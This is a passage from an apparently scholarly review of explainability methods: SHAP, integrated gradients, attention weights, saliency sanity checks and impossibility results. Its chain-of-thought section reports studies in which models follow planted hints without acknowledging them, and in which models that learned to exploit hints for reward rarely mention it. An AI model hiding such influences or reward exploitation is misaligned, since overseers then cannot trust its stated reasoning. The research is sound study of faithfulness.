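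The counts allow a rough estimate of how much each kind of paper contributed to the growth. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's three search phrases matched between 1,963 and 2,987 different papers from 2024, depending on how many contain more than one phrase. The total for 2018 was at most 55, so nearly all of the 2024 total is growth. Moshkovitz and colleagues' figures imply about 370 method papers a year at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL and CVPR together. Method papers would therefore make up half of the 2024 total only if other conferences and journals had published another 600 to 1,100 of them, which is possible because many accept such work. The remaining papers include reviews and user studies as well as applications.

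But these searches miss applied papers that mention SHAP without using any of the three phrases, and there may be many. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Research on machine learning-based clinical prediction models*, put the number of publications on clinical prediction models at nearly 250,000 by 2024. Many of these are older than SHAP or use simple regression, but if only one in a hundred included a SHAP chart, there would be about 2,500 such papers in medicine alone. A reasonable guess is that use accounts for at least half of the growth since 2019. Measuring the share would require classifying a random sample of papers from all fields.

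## Gradients, attention weights and written reasoning as explanations

LIME and Kernel SHAP run a model on many altered inputs, which is slow for a large neural network. Researchers have also proposed three kinds of explanation that require less computation: the gradient of a network's output, the attention weights that many text models compute, and the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. All three come from the network itself rather than a surrogate model, but this doesn't guarantee that they accurately reflect how the network produced its output.

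### Where the plain gradient fails

The gradient of a network's output F for feature i, written ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when that feature increases slightly. Software for training networks already calculates gradients, so a single backward pass through the network gives one for every pixel of a photograph. In a linear model, the gradient is simply the feature's weight, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives the feature's part of the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this product a reasonable starting point for deep networks too, but they show that it fails where the output has levelled off. Their example has one feature:

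F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a model has a single input, x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, although only x could have raised the output. The gradient correctly shows that increasing x slightly would not change the output, but it doesn't show where the output of 1 came from. An image classifier that is almost certain of a label can have the same problem, because the pixels that made it certain may now have tiny gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues found that plain gradients then tend to highlight irrelevant parts of the image.

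### Integrated gradients

To fix this, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of evidence, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in that feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

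Here α is the fraction of the path covered. In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the feature changes by 2, so its score is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

That is exactly the rise in the output. Integrated gradients always have this property, which is called completeness:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

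SHAP scores add up in the same way, but integrated gradients take much less computation for images. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. Shapley values require an average over many orderings of the features, and a single ordering of the pixels in a 100 × 100 image takes 10,000 runs of the network.

The scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline in the example were 1 instead of 0, the output would not change between baseline and input, and the feature would score 0. With a black image as the baseline, any black pixel in the photograph scores 0 because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0, even if the network recognised a dog by its black nose.

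Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also divide the same total differently. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight path between them, the first number is always the smaller, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values give each number 0.5, because the output rises only once both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective".

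Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight-path method is the only single-path method that always gives equal scores to two features with the same role and the same values. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so they don't make the method free of assumptions. Sundararajan and colleagues relied on mathematical requirements because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. For example, if the scores for a photograph of a butterfly highlight the leaf underneath it, the method may be wrong, or the network may be using the leaf.

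### Related methods, and gradients for text

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that return the same output for every input. They require identical scores in such cases, which integrated gradients provide. How much this requirement matters depends on what the explanation is for. A loan applicant has little reason to care how the lender's engineers built the model. But integrated gradients explain only the function a network computes, so they cannot show when two networks reach the same outputs by different steps.

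Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of a convolutional network. Each channel of that layer responds to some pattern and records where in the image it occurs. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient for the chosen label and adds them up to produce a coarse heatmap of regions instead of scores for single pixels. Some other saliency maps have a more basic fault, in that they barely change when researchers replace a network's learned weights with random ones.

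Gradient methods need some changes to work on a language model. A word cannot increase slightly, so researchers use its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. They calculate integrated gradients for each number and add them up to get a score for the word. The baseline is often an embedding of zeros. Points halfway between zero and a real embedding usually correspond to no word, so Frye and colleagues' objection to SHAP's impossible inputs applies here too. A chatbot's reply consists of many outputs, one for each word or part of a word, and each output has its own set of scores. LRP needed new rules for attention layers, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues supplied in 2024 with AttnLRP. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also use gradients to estimate the contributions of internal features.

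Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and academics who work with text models from December 2023 to September 2024. The interviewees mainly wanted explanations to be faithful and simple, and 11 of them (73 percent) reported low satisfaction with the methods they used. The sample is too small to generalise from.

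### What an attention weight is

Many text models seem to come with an explanation built in. The models in the dispute of 2019 were mostly LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention layer gives each hidden state hₜ a score sₜ, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average:

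αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

h = Σₜ αₜhₜ

The network makes its prediction from h. If the words "a", "total" and "waste" have scores of 0, 1 and 2, their weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The weight of 0.67 applies to the hidden state for "waste", and the LSTM has already mixed information from the other words into that state. So the weight doesn't show that the word "waste" was responsible for about two-thirds of a negative rating.

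### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance and whether different weights lead to different predictions. Both should hold if attention weights are faithful explanations. The tests covered text classification, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

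For the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTMs, depending on the dataset and class, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for simpler models that process each word separately. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the LSTMs' hidden states mix information from several words. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) supports this, since it found that attention agreed better with the importance of the hidden states than with the importance of the words. Jain and Wallace caution that gradients aren't a ground truth either, but gradients generally agreed much better than attention did with the effect of deleting a word.

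For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and often the prediction hardly moved. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste". The new weights emphasized "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01, where 0 is the most negative. Jain and Wallace concluded that a heatmap of the original weights is misleading, because an equally good heatmap would highlight different words. One exception was a model that detected diabetes from hospital notes. Shuffling its weights changed the positive predictions considerably, probably because a few words were decisive.

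Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients convincing, but not their second test. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace broke this link by choosing new weights for each text separately, without showing that any single model would produce them. The average film review in the data has 179 words, which the network reduces to one number, so many sets of weights will produce the same number, especially if the LSTM has already spread the review's negative tone across the hidden states.

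Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed fairer comparisons. They first tested whether the models needed attention by giving every word the same weight. On two news datasets this made almost no difference (on one, the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960), so they excluded both from the later tests. They also retrained the same model from different random starting points to see how much its attention weights vary by chance. For diabetes notes with a negative label they varied a lot, which makes the weights Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

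Next they trained a complete second model, the "adversary", to copy the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. They then used each model's attention weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word without its context.

| Dataset | Original LSTM | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, original's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
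|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The figures are F1 scores. Except on anaemia, a simple model did much better with the original weights than with the adversary's, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something real about which words matter. But the simple model's success doesn't prove that the LSTM relied on the same words. The results also support Jain and Wallace more than the title suggests. On film reviews, the adversary scored 0.905, as good as the original, although its attention was nearly as different as the measure allows. A single consistent model can therefore make nearly the same predictions with very different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that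 researchers who want one true, faithful account from attention should be cautious.

### Two standards of explanation

The two sides also meant different things by "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for a prediction, and they required a single account, or a few similar ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides an explanation, not the only one. If an explanation only has to be plausible, having others is no objection, but researchers have to ask people whether it is convincing, and neither paper did. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that Jain and Wallace's requirement makes sense if an explanation has to be faithful.

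A year later, Jacovi and Goldberg found that the two papers also tested faithfulness on different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assumed that if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, its reasoning is similar, so the explanations should be too. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful. In Rudin's example, a model based on race imitates one based on age and criminal history. An adversarial model might likewise use different steps from the original, so their heatmaps could differ and both be correct. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep looking for single counterexamples and would rather know where attention is faithful enough to use.

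*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not get them to produce different attention. Whether a convincing alternative attention pattern exists therefore seems to depend on the task. For the classifiers in the dispute, an attention heatmap can at most suggest which words to test.

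The experiments also involved networks with a single attention layer. Current language models have dozens, each with many sets of weights, and every layer mixes information between words again, so one attention map leaves out most of the computation. Researchers now tend to test whether an attention component matters by changing its output and seeing whether the model's answer changes, a technique called activation patching.

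### Testing written reasoning with hints

A chain of thought is easier to read than a heatmap, but nobody can check it directly against the model's decision process. Researchers avoid this problem by introducing a cause themselves. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switched to C, he counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. A few switches may be chance, because any change to a prompt can alter an answer. Even when the reasoning acknowledges the hint, the rest of it may be inaccurate.

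Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this type in 2023. In one, they arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always A. Models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote justifications that did not mention the pattern.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the model's written reasoning instead of the question. They cut it off early, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots, and checked whether the model's answer changed. One algebra question asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30 percent own at least one and 24 percent of those own four or more. The model correctly wrote 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 percent to 20 percent in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose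 4.67 percent. In this case the answer depended on the written steps.

The model's dependence on its written reasoning varied greatly by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60 percent of the time and raised accuracy from 28 to 43 percent. On easy school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time, and accuracy was 96 percent with or without it. The model had evidently settled on most of those answers before it wrote anything. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the model relied on its reasoning more than it did for any other task except AQuA, yet accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

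### Reasoning models

Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before answering. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often two of these models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, as Young reports. Chen and colleagues also found that models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

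Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and 10,276 answers switched to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7 percent, and model rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its 2025 result, but this may not be an improvement. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed.

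The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. Young also used a second procedure, which searched the reasoning for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent and ranked the kinds of hint in a different order.

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
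| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone gained unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint appears to be the most openly acknowledged according to the keyword search, but the second least according to Claude. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model notes the professor's opinion, claims to work the problem out independently, and arrives at the professor's wrong answer, the keyword search would count the reasoning as faithful even though it conceals the hint's influence. Claude's standard is closer to what faithfulness means,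 but Young did not check either procedure against human labels, so the rates are uncertain. Both procedures still found many switched answers with no acknowledgement of the hint.

A model's final answer usually reveals less about what influenced it than the full reasoning does. Many systems separate the "thinking" text from the final answer, and some show users only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer, drawn from 12 open-weight models. The hint was mentioned only in the thinking in 55.4 percent of cases, only in the answer in 0.5 percent, in both in about 32 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. A person who read only the answers would therefore find no mention of the hint in about 67 percent of cases.

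Hint tests also become less useful if models stop following hints. Anthropic has reported in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, that its recent models seldom use the hints. Ignoring a misleading hint is good behaviour, but it leaves few changed answers for measuring faithfulness. The test still works on the models in Young's study, where hints changed between 20 and 45 percent of answers, depending on the model.

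Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected solutions in which a model took a plainly illogical step and carried on as if it were valid. To test whether the models could recognise such steps, the researchers showed them their own solutions in a new conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its solutions in which people had confirmed an error. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of its other 56 solutions, which weakens this evidence.

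### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

The argument against treating a chain of thought as an explanation is that it is another output of the model. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer, and the computation behind the reasoning is just as hard to follow. Training rewards correct answers and text that people like, neither of which requires an accurate report of that computation. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning doesn't cause an answer just by coming before it, and on easy questions it mostly wasn't a cause.

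The reply is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing the steps down. The text is then part of the computation, because the model reads earlier steps as it produces later ones. Lanham and colleagues' algebra results fit this description. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit did not come from extra processing time alone. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the benefit probably did not come from information hidden in the phrasing either. Hint tests provide little evidence about such cases. A model can follow a hint to option C without writing anything, so the hint's absence from the text doesn't mean that a long calculation in the same text is false. Young cites Baker and colleagues for a weaker standard that may be enough in practice, which is that reasoning can help people detect misbehaviour even if it doesn't mirror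 the internal computation.

This reply is limited, because evidence that an answer depends on the written steps does not show that the steps are complete, or why the model chose them. For example, an applicant's name might lead a model to pick unfavourable assumptions for a loan calculation, which it then writes out correctly without mentioning the name. A partial remedy, which Young attributes to Lyu and colleagues, is to have the model translate a question into a program that a computer then runs. The program does produce the answer, but the translation remains unexplained, and many questions can't be written as programs.

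Models also need written steps for fewer tasks as they improve. Lanham and colleagues found that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied, and suggest that a model relies more on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it. Their main model dates from 2023, and a current one may solve the same algebra problems without writing anything. Treating a chain of thought as evidence therefore requires repeating the test for the model and task in question, by removing or altering the steps and checking whether the answer changes.

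## What tests and proofs show about feature attributions

Feature scores can't be checked against known correct answers, so researchers judge attribution methods indirectly. They alter the model and check whether the scores change, compare methods with one another, prove what the scores cannot show, or watch people use the scores. Each approach has exposed serious faults, though researchers have responded to most of the findings.

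### Saliency maps of random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method gives it much the same map as the trained network, the map can't explain what the trained network learned. Their largest test used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They replaced its weights with random ones in 17 steps, from the output end to the input end, and made new maps after each step. They also randomised single layers, and repeated the test on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

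Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Guided BackProp failed, because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. It calculates the gradient but discards negative values at every nonlinear step as it works back through the network, which produces sharp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's heatmap by Guided BackProp's map, also failed.

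Integrated gradients and the simpler product of gradient and input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by score and compared the rankings before and after randomization. The rankings stayed similar if they ignored the signs of the scores, but if they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. This happens because both methods multiply something like a gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on black, the black pixels have a value of 0, so they score 0 whatever the weights are. The shape of the digit survives even if the gradients are noise, and only the signs inside it change.

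In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Gradients and Grad-CAM again gave different maps from those for networks trained on the true labels, but Guided BackProp still assigned positive scores to most of the digit. The researchers use medical scans as an analogy. If an explanation stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, it cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses. They also show that an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model, produces pictures strikingly like some saliency maps. People expect a map to trace the object, so they can easily mistake an outline for an explanation.

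### Disputes about the random-weights test

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to an earlier workshop version of the study in *A Note About* (2018). They objected that this version ignored the signs of the scores and that it counted pixels with the same value as the baseline. Those pixels score zero in every network, so they make any two maps look more alike. The signed results in the later version support the first objection.

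Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of task. A digit is the only thing in its picture, so even a random network may respond mostly to the digit, which is also what a correct map would highlight. Similar maps from random and trained networks are therefore weak evidence about the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a random network's map should differ from the correct one. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a fixed list that included espresso. Guided BackProp and plain gradients highlighted both pictures for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. Yona and Greenfeld present these results as example maps, which Adebayo and colleagues distrusted as evidence, but the correct object was known in this case.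 They accept that a map has to depend on the model, but argue that the test is too weak to distinguish the two methods, because both pass once the task is fair.

The most thorough criticism comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also did poorly on the test. They show that pure noise gets almost the best possible result. One common measure of how similar two maps are is

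SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here A and B are matching patches of the two maps, μ is a patch's average, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If a method returns random pixels, the covariance is zero and the second factor shrinks to C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is close to zero. Low similarity counts as success in this test, so gradients of deep networks may do well partly because they look rather like noise.

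Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test, in which they replaced parts of an image with a blurred copy and checked whether the output changed most where the scores were highest. Guided BackProp and several versions of LRP did much better on this than plain or integrated gradients, nearly reversing the ranking from the randomisation test. They attribute the difference to randomising the network from the top, which leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output even when the layers above are random, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. This is a good reason not to expect a completely new map after partial randomisation, but it doesn't explain why Guided BackProp's maps stayed the same when every layer was random.

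Later evidence also points to a problem with Guided BackProp itself. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unmodified during backpropagation responded to randomisation. The tests seem to show that a method whose maps never depend on the weights is useless for debugging a model, but that the size of the change can't be used to rank the methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise calls the checks necessary but not sufficient.

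### How often methods disagree

Different attribution methods may give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The data scientists cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

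Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Suppose one method's top three features are debt (+), salary (−) and age (+), and another's are debt (−), age (+) and employment (−). Two of the three features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only debt has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Only age has the same sign, so sign agreement is also 1/3. No feature matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. Two other measures compare how the methods order all the features, or any the user selects.

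Krishna and colleagues applied six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) to models for tabular, text and image data. One model was a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods appeared to agree more on which features belonged in the top five. But with only seven features, any two top-five lists must share at least three, and random lists would share 71 percent of their features on average.

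Disagreement was worse for a text model that sorted news stories. Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict, since if two lists swap neighbouring words, neither word counts as a match. The correlation between whole rankings was higher, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for Kernel SHAP. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches (a correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

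Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS model and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 percent of the time and gradient times input 7.0 percent. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date. Almost another third were that one explanation better fitted the participant's intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, two suggested measuring faithfulness, seven used personal rules of thumb, and five had no way to decide. The paper's headline figure of 86 percent, for responses that revealed arbitrary rules or no solution, combines the last two groups, a total of 12 people.

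### Are the methods answering different questions?

Two methods can give conflicting scores and both be correct. Twenty-four of the 25 interviewees thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, but they still expected the methods to agree on the top features and their signs. Correct scores can differ even in sign. One interviewee described a refused loan for which one method scored bankruptcy as a reason for refusal and another scored it as a reason against. Suppose the model adds 0.5 to the refusal score for every past bankruptcy, the average applicant has 0.2 bankruptcies, and this applicant has none. The gradient is +0.5, because a bankruptcy would raise his refusal score. The SHAP score is 0.5 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.1, because having none lowers his refusal score relative to the average applicant's.

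The COMPAS results fit this account. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which measure the effect of a small change, agreed strongly with each other. So did gradient times input and integrated gradients, which measure a contribution relative to a baseline. But the two pairs disagreed with each other. The account doesn't explain every conflict, though. Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient methods disagreed strongly on single pixels, even though SmoothGrad and plain gradients measure similar things. Users also have to know what each method measures, and several participants in the study chose between methods by publication date.

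Testing faithfulness may not settle a disagreement between methods either. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studied networks that plan delivery routes and compared gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method. Altering the stop with the highest gradient score changed the network's decision in about half of the steps. The rates for the three methods were within 0.02 of one another, even though the methods emphasised different groups of features. Finding an influential stop therefore doesn't show that a method's explanation of the decision is the only reasonable one.

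### Why some questions have no answer in the scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits that apply to a whole class of methods, whereas test results might reflect badly chosen methods that someone could improve. The methods in this class are complete, meaning that their scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the models' separate scores. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorems also require a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. For some questions about what the model does, answers based on the scores can then be no more accurate than random guesses.

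For example, suppose a model has one input, x, whose baseline is 0 and whose value for the applicant is 2. Model A returns x/2, so its output at 2 is 1 and rising. Model B returns x up to 1.5 and then falls at the same rate, so its output at 2 is also 1, but falling. Completeness requires a score of 1 − 0 = 1 for both models, so a person who sees only the score cannot tell whether a slightly larger x would raise or lower the output. If the two models are equally likely, any answer is right half the time.

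The problem remains when a model has more features. Suppose we add to any credit model a function of salary alone that is zero at the baseline salary and at the applicant's salary, but very steep around the applicant's. Integrated gradients give this added function a score of zero, and so does SHAP with a single baseline applicant. Both methods are linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores, so the new model's scores are identical to the old one's. But the added function can reverse the effect of a small salary increase on the model's output. Rich model classes allow such bends but linear models do not, so a linear model's scores still show the direction of an effect.

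The plain gradient isn't complete, but in the one-input example it correctly gives 0.5 for model A and −1 for model B. It fails where the output has levelled off, though, so neither kind of score is better for every purpose.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three tasks: describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding features it should not rely on, and advising people how to change a decision. Their proofs show that the scores can fail at these tasks, but not how often this happens with models that people train. The scores remain usable for their original purpose of dividing the difference between an output and a baseline output among the features. They are also usable for simple classes of model and as hints about what to test. For the three tasks above, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly. In the example,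 one more run at x = 2.1 distinguishes the models, because model A returns 1.05 and model B returns 0.9.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit for strongly correlated features. Suppose debt and card balance are nearly identical, and two equally accurate models rely on them differently, one mainly on debt and the other mainly on card balance. A faithful ranking puts first the feature each model relies on more, a stable ranking is the same for both models, and a complete ranking, in this paper's sense, always puts one of the two features ahead. No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the argument, so the open question is how often real features are correlated enough for it to matter. A lender can avoid the problem by listing the two features as tied, but this makes the explanation less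 informative.

### An irrelevant feature with a higher score

Huang and Marques-Silva compare Shapley values with a strict logical standard. They look for the smallest sets of feature values that guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one such set, and otherwise irrelevant.

A small example is a bank that charges the following fees:

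| | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customer | $10 | $10 |
| New customer | $0 | $40 |

Shapley values can give all the credit for a prediction to an irrelevant feature. Suppose existing customers pay a $10 fee whether or not they are employed, while other people pay $0 if employed and $40 if not. For an employed existing customer, customer status is relevant because it guarantees the $10 fee, and employment is irrelevant. If the four combinations are equally common, the average fee is $15 overall, $5 for employed people and $10 for existing customers. Employment changes the expected fee by −$10 if it is considered first (from $15 to $5) and by $0 if it is considered second, so its Shapley value is −5. Customer status changes the expected fee by −$5 if it is considered first (from $15 to $10) and by +$5 if it is considered second (from $5 to $10), so its Shapley value is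 0. Interventional and conditional SHAP give the same scores here because the two features are independent.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) examines whether an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero score, whether it can outrank a relevant one, whether a relevant feature can score zero, and whether the first and third can happen together. All four happen in the example of the bank's fees. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves a stronger result for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. For any number of features above three, there is a function and an input for which no feature has a larger score, ignoring signs, than an irrelevant one.

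A defender of SHAP can reply that none of this breaks the rules behind the Shapley value. Those rules require a score of zero only for a feature that never matters, and employment matters for new customers. On this view, the critics have shown only that expected changes differ from logical guarantees, and their proofs don't show how common such functions are in practice. Even so, this customer would conclude from the chart that her job set her fee.

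One could keep the Shapley formula but replace the average output with 1 when the known features guarantee the output and 0 when they don't. Customer status would then score 1 and employment 0. Checking a guarantee for a large network takes a lot of computation, because it means showing that no combination of values for the remaining features changes the output.

### What people do with the scores

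A correct score can still mislead someone who doesn't know what it measures. In a 2020 study, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about their use of SHAP and an interpretable type of model. The participants tended to trust the tools too much, and few could describe the tools' charts accurately. Krishna and colleagues cite the study as evidence that data scientists cannot use such tools effectively for debugging. They also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. Developers can also deliberately build models for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

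Whether explanations improve decisions is a separate question from whether people understand them. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported experiments in which people worked with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved the results, but adding explanations brought no further gain and made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on whether the person and the AI together did better than the better of the two alone. DARPA's programme had found benefits mainly on difficult tasks, so explanations may help in some cases even if their average effect is near zero.

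Higher accuracy alone doesn't show whether people are judging an AI's advice better or just accepting more of it. A doctor who is right 70 percent of the time would improve to 80 percent by accepting every answer from an AI that is right 80 percent of the time. A chart that led her to do so would look like a successful explanation, though she would no longer catch any of the AI's errors. Trials therefore need to report separately how often people accept correct and incorrect advice.

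Medicine has many studies of explainable AI, but they have not sufficiently validated its practical value in real settings, according to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025). The reviewers searched five databases in May 2024 and found 274 candidate papers on healthcare. They excluded 84 that had no user study, 39 that did not evaluate the explanation, and 18 whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training who judged predictions of breast cancer. These and other exclusions left 82 papers. The reviewers note that most papers measure understanding, trust or performance.

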